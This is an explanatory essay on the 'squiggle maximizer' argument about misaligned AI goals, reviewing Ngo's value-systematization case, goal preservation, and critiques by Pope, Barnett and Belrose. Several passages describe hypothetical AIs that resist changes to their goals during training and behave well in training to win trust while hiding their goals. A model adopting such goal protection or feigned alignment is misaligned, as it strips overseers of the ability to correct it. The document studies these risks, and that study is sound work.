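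A goal that counts tiny things can still favour a large object. The diamond maximizer counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and atoms on the surface of a crystal usually have fewer such bonds. In a cube only ten atoms across, roughly half of the atoms are on the surface, so the AI would do better with bigger diamonds.

Which pattern scores highest can also depend on more than mass. $U_{\text{ring}}$ weights each ring by how long it lasts, so under a similar formula, a pattern with half the mass that lasted a third as long would yield only two thirds of the total. If energy ran out before matter, the AI would prefer the pattern that took the least energy to build and maintain, which might not be the smallest.

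Much of the argument depends on the phrase "still counts". Take an AI whose goal is to increase the number of smiles. If the smallest face it accepts has a million atoms, the matter in one 70-kilogram person could make more than $10^{21}$ faces. If it accepts only the smiles of living human beings, its best world contains a great many people, who may lead terrible lives, rather than squiggles. Whether the AI would prefer a molecular pattern therefore depends on where training happened to set the boundary of the concept, which this calculation doesn't determine.

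Yudkowsky has treated the small size as a plausible guess, and the rest of his argument does not depend on it. He said that nickel squiggles the size of a solar system would be worth no more than tiny ones.

### Goals with other optima

Diminishing returns look like an easy way to avoid squiggles, but they often fail. Suppose that an AI's utility grows as the square root of the number of rings, and that it also cares about people in the same way:

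$$U = \sqrt{n_{\text{ring}}} + \sqrt{n_{\text{person}}}$$

To maximize this sum, the AI should divide its matter in inverse proportion to the weight of one unit of each thing. A person weighs $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ times as much as a ring, so rings get $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ grams for every gram that goes to people. Even if the AI used the Earth's entire mass, people would get less than two kilograms, which isn't enough to make one person.

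Steeper diminishing returns leave more matter for people. If the AI adds logarithms instead of square roots, the best division gives half of the matter to people and half to rings, regardless of how much a person or a ring weighs. A ceiling on the value of rings also helps. An AI that gains nothing from rings after the first million needs only $2 \times 10^{-14}$ grams of carbon to make them, although it might keep using resources to protect them or check its count.

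Valuing variety would not by itself prevent squiggles either. If a second copy of a pattern were worth nothing, the AI would have no reason to repeat one ring forever, but it could still fill the universe with rings that were all unique. Carbon has two stable isotopes, and a ring of 1,000 carbon atoms can combine them in more than $10^{297}$ distinguishable ways. To prevent squiggles, the AI would have to count only differences that a small molecule cannot contain, such as those between two lives or two novels.

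*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) provides some evidence on whether current models seek variety without being told to. It reports how often models repeated a goal when they could choose what to work on. In one version of the task, GPT-5 did so 99% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60%, compared with 39% for Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Sticking to one goal may just be a sensible way to do well at a short task, so these results are little evidence of what kind of universe the models would want.

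Value can also depend on how things are arranged over a large area. If the goal is a working city, a cubic micrometre of city has no value, and the smallest thing that counts is enormous. Such goals can go badly wrong without producing a molecular pattern.

Limits of place or time change the optimum differently. An AI that values only the rings in one warehouse this year gains nothing by making rings in another galaxy. It would still fill the warehouse, and it may take power and materials from outside or keep people out to do so, because the limit restricts only which rings count toward the goal, not what the AI may do to achieve it.

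### Could the goal itself be about a pattern?

In the examples so far, the tiny pattern is what best satisfies a goal about something else, such as loops or smiles. The separate claim that training could produce a goal about the squiggles themselves is harder to support for a system that learns from text and human-scale tasks.

A language model is trained on a lot of chemistry text and can represent a ring of 1,000 carbon atoms as easily as a pet parrot, but it has no reason to value such rings. Training attaches value to features that go along with reward. In the maze, "red" could replace "door" because every door was red. The number of carbon rings in the world, however, does not vary with whether a chatbot gives a polite answer or fixes a bug.

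Human evolution doesn't support this claim much either. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of certain genes, and genes are molecular patterns. A gram of DNA could hold about 150 billion copies of a person's genome, but people who know this don't want to mass-produce those copies. Their ancestors had no concept of a gene, so selection worked through things they could notice, such as sweetness, a partner or a crying child. Yudkowsky's example is therefore good evidence that an optimizer can produce minds that don't share its objective, but those minds ended up with goals on a human scale.

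A goal about a molecular pattern could still arise, for example, if developers trained an AI to design materials or drugs and calculated its reward from the positions of atoms. Molecular features would then regularly vary with reward, and the AI could come to value one of them for its own sake, as the key-collecting agent apparently came to value keys. In this case the pattern would have begun as part of a human request, so it would be less of an accident than the restatement suggests.

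The goal could also come from the reward itself, a number stored in computer memory as a microscopic arrangement of charge. An AI that valued a high number in that place might start to value every similar arrangement once it could rebuild its surroundings. Yudkowsky's account of the seventh, undetected goal allows for something like this, since he suggests that the AI's final utility function might have grown out of a reward counter. But language models do not normally see the counter, because the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network without giving it to the network as an input.

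An AI could also give another system the goal of making whatever pattern the AI itself valued most. If thousand-atom rings had the highest $V$ of anything it could build, it might make simpler machines whose only goal was to make rings and send them to other stars. A careful AI would hesitate, because the machines would keep making rings after the AI had discovered something better. Some writers propose a more general route, in which growing intelligence by itself pushes goals toward simple patterns.

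Researchers can make an arbitrary symbol rewarding. Williams describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small language model to cross a grid whose tiles were emoji. One emoji carried a reward, another a penalty, and the third a small penalty at each step. The emoji had no value outside the game, but they were part of the model's text and the researchers chose them, so the experiment does not show an arbitrary goal appearing by accident.

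Nobody appears to have reported a trained system whose goal is a microscopic physical pattern. The experiments described here could hardly have found one, because they offered their systems coloured shapes, words, images and written outcomes on a human scale. Researchers could extend the method of Mazeika and colleagues by adding outcomes that differ only in the number of molecules of some kind, then checking whether a model's preference grows steadily with that number. A positive result would be very surprising, but a negative one would rule out only the patterns tested. It would be little evidence against the model having some other goal that is best met by filling the world with squiggles once the model is able to make them.

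## Does growing intelligence itself push goals toward squiggles?

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that an AI's goals may drift toward squiggles as it becomes more intelligent, because more intelligent agents compress what they know and the simplest goals resemble squiggle maximization. In his account, nobody has to reward an AI for making molecular patterns, because it could start with ordinary goals and simplify them until they were about patterns. The argument gives some reason to expect that an intelligent agent will describe its goal briefly. But it has a serious gap, because the agent can shorten the description without changing the goal, and a simple goal need not be about anything small.

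Ngo presented the argument, without endorsing it, as the version of Yudkowsky's case for inner misalignment that he wished he had known a few years earlier, and he devoted two more posts to objections. Yudkowsky doesn't fully accept it either. *distributed vs centralized agents* (2026), also by Ngo, notes that Yudkowsky disagrees with Ngo's emphasis on compression.

When Ngo asked how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to value mainly small molecular squiggles, Yudkowsky guessed about one in four. He had never considered the question, and said his guess might be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He also said it wouldn't shock him if such an AI's goals were far more complicated than human ones. Training might produce preferences much faster than evolution and experience do in people, and some of those preferences might survive the AI's later reflection. His argument therefore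 doesn't depend on goals becoming simple.

### Intelligence as compression

Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to discover patterns in the world and use them. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can remember "cat" and any details the word doesn't cover, and forget the individual pixels. Compression programs shrink files in a similar way. The best-known advocate of this view of intelligence is Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who created a prize for compressing text. Ngo thinks Hutter's ideas gained support from the success of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts.

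A model that predicts a text better can also be used to compress it into less space. If the model gives the next word a probability $p$, a suitable code can record that word in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten.

But only the record of the text has to get shorter, and the model may get longer. The total length is

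$$L = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

and an extra gigabyte of model is worth having if it saves more than a gigabyte of data. An AI that has a great deal to predict may compress the world best with a very large model, which leaves plenty of room for a complicated goal. Ngo's premise is that strong forces will push a superintelligence's representations to become highly compressed, whatever process supplies those forces. To reach squiggles, the same forces have to act on the goal.

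### What the simplest goals look like

Ngo suggests that the simplest goals have two properties. One is that they are linearly decomposable, meaning that the agent can score many small parts of the world separately and add up the scores. If a history $h$ consists of parts $h_1, h_2, \ldots$, then:

$$U(h) = \sum_i u(h_i)$$

In the carbon-ring goal, each ring adds its own lifetime to the total regardless of the other rings, so the goal needs no rules about how one ring changes the value of another. Without this property, a goal with just 100 parts could need rules for as many as 4,950 pairs.

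A sum of this kind also tends to make the best world repetitive. If every region of space has the same resources and the same scoring rule, the best arrangement for one region is best for all of them, so the AI can work it out once and copy it. A goal that grows as the square root of the total number of rings can't be added up region by region. Two regions with 100 rings each would score 10 separately but only about 14.1 together.

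The other property is broad scope. "Make as many squiggles as possible in this room" has a narrow scope, and it is harder to define than it looks. An AI would need to know whether the doorway counts, and what happens to the room if somebody removes a wall. Limits such as "on this planet" or "in our lightcone" are easier to state in scientific terms. (Our lightcone is the part of the universe that something starting from here could reach without travelling faster than light.)

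Ngo first proposed goals with no limit, which seem even simpler, but dropped them after the researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate constraints on rational choice. For example, they can give a gamble infinite expected utility. Suppose an agent has a 1/2 chance of gaining 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of gaining 4, a 1/8 chance of gaining 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and the agent would give up any finite amount of utility for the gamble.

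Ngo called these arguments about simplicity vague and speculative, and some short goals don't fit them. "Make the longest possible unbroken chain of carbon atoms" is about as simple as the carbon-ring goal, but success depends on how all the atoms are connected, so the best outcome is one enormous object. People would be no safer from an AI with this goal, but it would not fill the universe with tiny patterns.

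### How values might become simpler

In an earlier post, *Value systematization*, Ngo used that term for the process in which an agent learns to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to science, where physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. People sometimes do the same with their values, as when a child's desire to win games grows into an adult's desire for large achievements.

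An AI might start with values close to the behaviour that earned reward, such as emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy. It might then come to see both as cases of gaining influence over people. Ngo also suggests that an AI that valued high reward might end up valuing a certain type of molecular squiggle, but he doesn't describe the steps in between. The example about influence is easier to believe, because the new value plainly covers the old ones.

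Training might not stop the drift, because an AI that knew it was in training could behave well to win its makers' trust, whatever its goal was. Its reward would then depend very little on the goal, and the pressure toward simpler networks could keep simplifying the goal without changing the AI's behaviour.

### The comparison with hedonium

Ngo's main example of this process in people is utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about as much welfare as possible. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, but come to treat honesty, dignity and kindness as approximations to welfare or ways of promoting it. Their everyday behavior may stay the same, but their answers to unusual thought experiments can change radically.

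Ngo ranks theories of welfare by how much of what people ordinarily value each one gives up for simplicity. Objective-list theories keep many separate goods, and someone has to specify each one. Preference theories replace the list with whatever people want, so a seemingly meaningless preference counts as much as a sensible one. Hedonic theories count only pleasure.

Some hedonic utilitarians don't mind whether pleasure occurs in human minds. They talk of filling the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most happiness. Ngo writes that once scientists knew which small brain circuits produced pleasure best, making hedonium would essentially be squiggle maximization, with those circuits as the squiggles. An AI might arrive at squiggles of its own for similar reasons, although they would appeal to even fewer people.

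The comparison shows that intelligent beings can simplify their values until the best world they can describe is one small pattern repeated everywhere. But a hedonic utilitarian values pleasure, and wants hedonium only as the best way to produce it. If neuroscientists found a circuit that produced more pleasure, the utilitarian would want that one instead. The example is therefore much better evidence for a drift toward goals that a tiny pattern happens to satisfy best than for a drift toward goals about the pattern itself. Hedonium would also be valuable if hedonic utilitarians are right about welfare, whereas squiggles are worthless by definition.

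A commenter doubted that people who call themselves hedonic utilitarians have such simple values, since they may also listen to complex music and raise families. Ngo agreed that most are not fully committed, but he found it striking that they care about making hedonium at all. He also found it somewhat worrying that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, though he cited no data for this. Even if the correlation exists, the reason may be that people who enjoy abstract reasoning are more likely both to read moral philosophy and to like simple theories.

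Morality may also be an unusual case. *Value systematization* points out that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. Someone who enjoys both mangoes and cheese doesn't conclude that they should eat only what the two have in common. An AI's values might be more like tastes than moral principles.

### Knowledge has to be quick to use

Ngo's follow-up post begins with the trade-off between simplicity and speed. The Standard Model of particle physics implies all of chemistry in theory, but deriving most facts about everyday objects from its equations is very hard. People therefore remember many facts that they could derive in principle, and so do language models. A superintelligence would be better at these derivations but would still save time by remembering the results. One commenter made the related point that a simpler representation is not a sign of intelligence if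 it works less well, and that an AI with enough storage doesn't need it.

Ngo accepted that this makes his premise about compression much less plausible, and replaced compression with what he calls systematicity. An agent's knowledge is systematic to the extent that it forms a hierarchy in which the agent could use the simple representations at the top to rederive those at the bottom.

His example is a park ranger who knows a huge number of facts about the park's animals and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger could now forget some of the facts and work them out again when needed, but keeping them is more useful. The theory gives the ranger categories to sort them into, such as altruism toward relatives, and makes it easier to predict how a new species will behave. The ranger's knowledge takes up at least as much space as before and is better organized.

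Ngo compares simple representations to companies with few employees, and systematic ones to companies with few competing power blocs. A large company works better if a higher authority settles disagreements and if news reaches everyone who needs it. He thinks intelligent minds will face similar pressures, though he says nobody can yet justify this rigorously.

The change makes the premise easier to believe but weakens its connection to squiggles. *Value systematization* notes that even a superintelligence will have concepts at many scales. "Maximizing power" and "maximizing intelligence" may be fairly simple values for such a mind, and Ngo thinks "maximizing human flourishing" might be nearly as simple. The park ranger's theory is about populations and traits, so learning it gives the ranger no reason to start caring about molecules.

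Another commenter asked what it means for a single concept to be simple. A network might mark the presence of a dog with one active neuron, even though computing that signal from pixels is very complicated. Ngo replied that the representation of a dog should include the neurons for fur, noses and barking, because the agent needs that information to use the concept. Otherwise, all concepts with their own neuron would be equally simple.

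A full representation of "dog" takes a lot of space, but an AI that deals with dogs has to store it anyway. If the AI also values dogs, its goal only needs to point to that concept, and twenty bits are enough to pick out one concept from a million. An AI that replaced a goal about people with one about molecules would therefore save very little space, unless it also stopped needing to understand people. It could save more if the goal about people had to specify answers to many questions that made no difference to its predictions, such as exactly which altered or simulated beings count as people.

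### Goals and beliefs may simplify differently

The argument also assumes that whatever compresses an agent's beliefs will compress its goals. But only beliefs have to match the world, so a superintelligence with very systematic science might still want something complicated. Some people are optimistic for this reason. They expect AIs to understand human concepts anyway, and think it may be quite easy to point an AI's goals at those concepts.

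Ngo gives two reasons to doubt that goals are so separate. The first is that the line between goals and beliefs is fuzzy. Wanting money to travel is roughly the same as believing that money would help one travel, and even wanting something for its own sake may be much like believing that it would be good. This reply is weak because an experiment can correct an AI's false belief about chemistry but not its "belief" that carbon rings would be good, at least not in the same way. The belief about carbon rings therefore need not become simpler for the same reasons.

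His other reason is that systematic goals are useful. An agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to choose between them will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also look for unusual opportunities that its existing categories don't cover. If it decides each case arbitrarily, its concepts will become more and more complicated, so it has a reason to look for a unifying principle. Moral philosophers face the same choice when a thought experiment goes against their theory, and some add exceptions while others accept the counterintuitive result.

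Conflict gives an agent a reason to settle how much it values one thing against another, but the answer need not be simple. An agent that cares about 100 kinds of thing could make perfectly consistent trade-offs by giving each one its own weight. Mazeika and colleagues used a separate mean and variance for each outcome, even for the language models with the most coherent preferences. A shorter formula might fit the same choices, but coherence alone doesn't guarantee that one exists.

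### Agents protect the goals they have

Even if there is pressure toward simple goals, something might stop it before it produces squiggles. People could try to stop it by inspecting the AI's internal workings, training it on cases designed to expose bad goals, or choosing a different architecture. Ngo thinks success is very plausible, especially if people have powerful AI tools to help them, but he doesn't want to rely on it. Advocates of the squiggle scenario generally doubt that such methods will keep working as AI approaches superintelligence.

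The objection Ngo finds most compelling is that the AI itself would resist the drift in its goals, for the same reason a paperclip maximizer would avoid changing its utility function. The AI might even give up some intelligence to keep its goals. Unlike the hope that people will prevent the drift, this objection does not weaken as AIs become more intelligent. *Value systematization* adds that early AIs may be more conservative about their values than people are. Brains are much more limited than artificial networks in size and in the data they learn from, so AIs may have less need to simplify their values.

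Ngo develops the objection in *Coalitional agency*, where he admits that no agent can keep its goals entirely fixed while its concepts change. He imagines a medieval believer whose main goal is for their soul to go to heaven, but who then concludes that neither souls nor heaven exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it into something like avoiding torture while alive. To keep it unchanged, they would have to base their actions on ever more convoluted guesses about what would follow if God existed.

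Ngo therefore expects agents to compromise between keeping their old goals and systematizing them. He models an agent's goals as smaller agents that bargain with one another and with the agent's general wish to make its goals more systematic. A goal that gained influence early may keep some of it even after other parts of the agent have become far more intelligent. The final goals depend heavily on the original ones. Squiggle maximization is the extreme case, in which the wish for systematic goals has unlimited bargaining power.

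It isn't clear why the bargains would last. A later, more intelligent version of the agent may find that an earlier one made a burdensome promise out of ignorance. Ngo hopes that agents would keep such promises so that their future selves would keep the ones they make now, but he describes the approach as speculative and vague. In 2026 he still had not formally defined the kind of agent he had in mind.

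The objection also depends on when an AI becomes able to protect its goals. It must first understand that training might change them and have some way to interfere, such as choosing its own training data or persuading its developers. By then training may already have changed its goals a great deal, and the AI will protect whatever goals it has, even if it has become a squiggle maximizer. Ngo says the objection counts mainly against squiggles and much less against other misaligned goals, which an AI would defend just as firmly against its makers.

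### Simple in whose terms?

A commenter on Ngo's posts disputed the inference from simple descriptions to simple goals. How simple a goal is depends on the concepts the agent uses to describe it, so an agent with better concepts can shorten the description without changing the goal.

The commenter imagined an unintelligent AI that has to choose a number from 1 to 10 and whose goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. It then becomes more intelligent and understands that it has to choose an even number. The description of the goal is now shorter, but the same five numbers satisfy it.

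There are 1,024 possible sets of numbers from 1 to 10, so an AI with no relevant concepts needs 10 bits to specify one. If it has learned 16 concepts that apply to numbers, including "even", it needs only 4 bits to specify the set of even numbers.

Let $d_O(G)$ be the length of the shortest description of goal $G$ in ontology $O$. Better concepts may make $d_{\text{new}}(G)$ smaller than $d_{\text{old}}(G)$, and Ngo's premise about compression supports this. But to drift toward squiggles, the agent would have to abandon $G$ for a different goal $G'$ because $d_{\text{new}}(G')$ is smaller than $d_{\text{new}}(G)$, and the commenter saw no reason to believe it would.

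Information theory helps only a little here. The shortest descriptions of the same thing in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. For very long descriptions, the choice of language hardly matters. But the translator may be much longer than the description of a goal, so the choice of language can still change which of two short goals counts as simpler.

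The commenter also appealed to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that an agent's goal is independent of its beliefs about the world. Ngo replied that the thesis doesn't make all possible agents equally likely. If goals and beliefs were completely uncorrelated, a superintelligence would be as likely as a person to have goals about souls or about phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released.

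Ngo's main reply was that new concepts can make an old goal longer to describe. Suppose somebody who thinks the Earth is flat wants to reach its edge, and then learns that it is round. To keep the original goal, they would have to describe a world where the known laws of physics are wrong, every photograph from space is fake and governments are hiding the truth. They would more naturally adopt a similar goal that is simple to describe in terms of their new concepts, such as going into space, reaching one of the poles or extending the frontiers of exploration.

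He thought a milder version of this could happen with concepts that remain meaningful but become messy. Someone might care about air while believing it is a basic substance, then learn that it is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. They would have to decide whether air with slightly different proportions or at a very different pressure still counted. To avoid these decisions, they might start to care about gas in general. A deeper theory might then make "gas" a messy concept too, and their goal would change again.

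The commenter accepted that several old goals might turn into the same new one, but still expected the new goal to mean nearly the same as the old one when translated back. The number example supports this only when the new ontology contains an exact equivalent, as "even" is for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Researchers have proposed formal methods for translating goals, but Ngo and the commenter disagreed about whether an agent would give up part of its goal to get a simpler one.

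Ngo's examples show that an agent sometimes has to change its goal or sacrifice a lot to keep it, but not that the new goal will be about anything small. Space travel and polar exploration are human-scale activities, and "gas" is broader than "air" but no more microscopic. The agent's choice also depends on why it had the old goal. A diver who wants air to breathe will care about its composition and pressure, and will not accept gas in general just because it is easier to define.

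An agent's goal could still change a lot through many small steps if the agent compared each new version only with the one before. An agent that noticed this pattern could stop it by comparing each proposed change with its original goal. Whether it would do so depends on how strongly it wants to preserve that goal, which is why Ngo's favourite objection matters so much to this dispute.

### More intelligent creatures with more complicated goals

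Another commenter thought that the animal kingdom showed the opposite trend. From single-celled paramecia to dogs to people, goals seem to become more complex as intelligence increases. The mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compressed understanding of calculus than most people, but he also understands a great deal of mathematics that they can't represent, and he wants to prove theorems whose statements they couldn't follow. Intelligence might therefore make each goal simpler to describe while giving the agent many more things to want.

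The commenter who had raised the number example considered the possible reply that an agent with finer concepts could adopt new, very simple goals that less intelligent agents can't state. Such an agent could also adopt new complicated goals, so its finer concepts give no reason to expect it to end up with a simple one.

Comparisons between species are weak evidence either way, because evolution gave each species its desires, and differences in those desires are not due to intelligence alone. Some of the added complexity in more intelligent species may also be in their plans rather than their goals. A mathematician may want to prove an obscure theorem out of curiosity, a motive that a much simpler animal might share. *Value systematization* makes a similar point about utilitarians, whose single value may require very complicated plans. A squiggle maximizer would also have an enormous number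 of complicated subgoals, such as designing spacecraft and predicting what governments would do.

### Goals about computations

Another comment questioned whether a superintelligence's goals would be about physical patterns at all. In some theories of rational choice, an agent thinks of itself as an algorithm that may be running in many places at once, and chooses what all those copies will do. The commenter suggested that such an agent might come to think of its goals in the same way, and care about what certain algorithms do, or about the properties of mathematical structures, wherever and however they are run.

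That agent would want as much computing power as it could get, and would turn matter into computers. It would care about the shape of their parts only to the extent that it affected their efficiency. It could be just as dangerous for people, but it would not fill the universe with squiggles. The proposal is as speculative as Ngo's, and nothing about intelligence alone seems to force an agent to value abstract things over physical ones. But some abstract goals are very simple. "Calculate as many digits of pi as possible" has a shorter description than the carbon-ring goal, and making rings would not be the best way to achieve it.

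## What does the restatement concede to critics of the paperclip example?

The restatement concedes most of what critics disliked about the paperclip story. It accepts that nobody would order a powerful AI to make paperclips, that such an AI would understand what people wanted, and that its goals would come from training rather than from a formula somebody wrote. But because the bad goal now has to come from training instead of one careless instruction, the argument needs a premise that the paperclip story didn't, a claim about what training tends to produce.

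### "Nobody would give that order"

In the LessWrong discussion that followed Yudkowsky's 2022 tweet, one commenter wrote that no one would ever create a paperclip maximizer, and feared that people who realized this might conclude that AI posed no serious risk. According to a later reply, developers who made a stupid mistake about the objective would more likely train an AI to maximize something like "happiness".

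The squiggle version concedes all of this, and the older version didn't really deny it. LessWrong's former entry presented paperclips as an illustration. It described the goal as "very unlikely to be implemented" and less emotionally loaded than curing cancer or winning wars. The orthogonality thesis is also compatible with the complaint, because it concerns only which minds are possible. Arbital contrasts the thesis with claims that some outcome is inevitable, such as that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, find it stupid and start to value all sapient life.

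The remaining dispute is whether sensible intentions are enough. Another commenter complained that the paperclip maximizer has no overriding goal of avoiding harm, obeying people or shutting down when told to, so somebody has in effect designed it without an off switch. That is a fair objection to the factory story. In the squiggle story, the makers tried to instil something like those goals, but training instilled something else. This requires training to get both the main goal and the safeguards wrong in the same AI, and the makers to miss it until too late.

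In some people's version of the example, the AI is still given an order, but a reasonable one. It does exactly what its makers say, so any imprecision in the request becomes dangerous. This applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people want once somebody optimizes hard for it. This version describes outer misalignment, and it has a real precedent in the game-playing AI whose boat circled for points. The restatement doesn't refute it, though Yudkowsky says it isn't what he meant.

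### "A capable AI would know what people meant"

Hibbard made this complaint in 2006, and Richard Loosemore took it up in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. In the comments, Loosemore proposed an AI that checks its plans against a massive number of constraints drawn from context, and challenged his opponents to name any kind of failure that those constraints could miss. One reader suggested that perhaps no plan would satisfy every constraint, in which case the AI would do nothing useful.

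Rob Bensinger had already given the usual reply in 2013, in an essay about a genie that grants wishes. He argued that a genie that ruins a wish may have understood it perfectly well and not cared what the wisher meant. It need not have been too stupid to understand, too weak to succeed, or malicious.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the same distinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *Orthogonality*, uses microscopic titanium cubes instead of squiggles and repeats the argument that an AI could want for its own sake anything that people would make for pay. An AI that wanted cubes could pass a written ethics exam and be better than people at working out which act is most moral, but it would choose whichever act made the most cubes.

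People who tell the squiggle story concede that the AI will understand, but deny that it will therefore care. This answers Hibbard well, but is a weaker reply to someone who proposes using the AI's understanding to give it the right goal in the first place.

### What did earlier writers say would be hard?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) said that MIRI's writers had predicted two difficulties. The first was specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, which Barnett said was turning out to be easier than expected. The second was getting an AI to care about maximizing that function. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always thought the second was hard and had never said that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. But he had found many passages in which its writers also treated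 the first as hard.

In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and attributed the flood partly to Mickey's objective, which left out other things Mickey cared about. By 2023, GPT-4 would already generally do what a user intended and give reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett stressed that people could ask GPT-4 which outcomes were good and get an answer, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie or keep silent. A successor to GPT-4 might serve as an adequate scoring function.

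Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes mattered because developers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which he thought was much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them even though they were never the main obstacle. He admitted that he had not expected GPT-4. Barnett answered that his post had explicitly disclaimed the view Yudkowsky was rebutting.

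A commenter then tried to state the disagreement in terms of information, and Barnett accepted the summary of his side. If human values are complicated, an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance, but once a good judge exists, "call GPT and ask it what's good" is a very short instruction. Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short and doesn't solve alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slower than the AI and know little about its situation, while a judge inside the AI could use everything the AI knew.

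Another commenter argued that a shorter description of the intended goal is no help if the descriptions of bad goals get shorter too. Suppose that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training will produce it. If the intended goal takes 300 bits and a bad one that does equally well in training takes 290, the bad goal is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely. An AI with a better model of the world might need only 30 and 20 bits, and the ratio would still be 1,024. Nobody knows the actual lengths, and they could just as easily favour the intended goal. But the example shows why a model's excellent grasp of human values isn't enough to settle which goal training will produce.

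Barnett has the stronger historical argument, at least about how MIRI's writers presented the problem in public. The broom story is about a badly specified objective, and people who retold it learned that lesson. His proposed scoring function is a weaker answer to the squiggle story. It only has to match an average person's judgement, which may be enough for comparing ordinary plans. But an AI that searched every possible outcome for the highest score would look for places where the function was wrong. The strange strings that Christian and colleagues found in reward models show that even a much smaller search can find such errors.

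The reply that models know but don't care also limits what its supporters can infer from bad behaviour. One participant asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and had none itself. People who say that good behaviour in a chatbot is no evidence about its motives can't easily treat bad behaviour as evidence of alien ones. If they think today's models are too simple to have preferences, neither kind of behaviour shows much about the goals of later systems.

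### "Modern systems are trained"

A commenter in an older LessWrong discussion of brain-like learning machines thought the orthogonality thesis might be true of all possible minds and still not matter, because it might not be feasible to program in a goal like "maximize paperclips". People who tell the squiggle story agree that nobody will program the goal in. They have to show that training produces bad goals anyway, and Yudkowsky has relied heavily on the example of human evolution to argue this.

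Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticized the comparison with evolution in 2023. He matched three levels of human learning to three levels of machine learning: the genome to the training code, the connections in a brain to the network's weights, and the momentary activity of neurons to the network's activations. Evolution changes only the genome, and each person then learns values from scratch in the world they are born into. Training instead adjusts the weights directly, much as a person's experience adjusts the brain.

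This matters for the standard example of ice cream, which people love although their ancestors never ate it. Yudkowsky treats it as a case of desires that suited the old environment and went astray in a new one. Pope points out that no mind trained in the old environment is involved. A modern child eats ice cream, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the child wants more. He concludes that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions, though he admits that this is hard when nobody knows exactly what a learned reward function rewards. A critic replies that Pope has conceded the main point, because Yudkowsky was warning about rewards that lead a learner somewhere unwelcome. The critic is right that the danger remains, but in Pope's account it comes from rewarding the wrong things, which developers can look for. The example therefore lends less support to the idea that an unwanted goal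 could appear even when the rewards are right.

Pope also disputed a guess by Yudkowsky that comes close to predicting squiggles. Yudkowsky had suggested on a podcast that an AI trained very hard to predict humans might come to like tiny "pseudo-things" that met its definition of a human and were much easier to predict. Pope thought this confused what a system does with what it wants. Water settles where its gravitational energy is lowest, but it doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower still. Human brains learn to predict what their eyes will see, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make the task easier. He later said he had overstated this a little, because some people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. Even so, the human example is good evidence against assuming that a trained system will want its training objective, an assumption Yudkowsky rejects elsewhere.

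Finally, Pope argued that some goals are much easier to instil than others because the data contain more examples of people pursuing them. The data contain a great many examples of people being helpful, but almost none of people trying to duplicate a strawberry cell by cell, a task Yudkowsky had proposed as a test of alignment. They presumably contain no examples of people devoting their lives to rings of 1,000 carbon atoms. Pope's argument therefore counts strongly against an AI acquiring a goal about a molecular pattern. It counts less against an AI acquiring a goal about smiles or approval that a molecular pattern would satisfy best, because examples of people who value smiles don't show what a far more powerful agent would do to get as many as possible.

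### Do the many ways of going wrong count?

Another part of the book's online supplement argues that an AI might aim at something other than what its makers trained it for because "there are many ways to perform well in training". *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals while pretending to be aligned. According to that argument, schemers could have a wide variety of goals and non-schemers only benign ones, so there are more possible schemers, and a trained AI is likely to be one.

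Nora Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work. In Yudkowsky's example of smiles in tiny images, nearly all the rules that fitted the fifteen labelled pictures would be useless on new ones. Yet image recognition works on new pictures, because networks are much more likely to learn some rules than others. Counting possibilities without weighting them by likelihood treats unlikely ones as if they were likely.

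A defender of this criticism illustrated it with a biased coin. If it lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, infinitely many guesses about its bias are wrong, but anyone can be confident that the chance of heads is roughly between 57% and 63%. The defender also recalled that researchers fixed the coin agent by putting the coin somewhere random in just a couple of per cent of training episodes. Countless bizarre rules would still have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one.

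People on the other side replied that they do weight the possibilities, and that unwanted goals are still far more likely under any reasonable weighting. The critic asked why that argument wouldn't also rule out speech synthesis, or assistants that follow instructions in many languages after instruction training in English alone. A MIRI employee then asked why the simplest goal that fits the data should be a safe one. The critic offered no general answer. The critic said that today's language models seem fairly safe because people can look at the text they learn from, but that this will stop being true when AIs train other AIs on generated data too fast for anyone to monitor.

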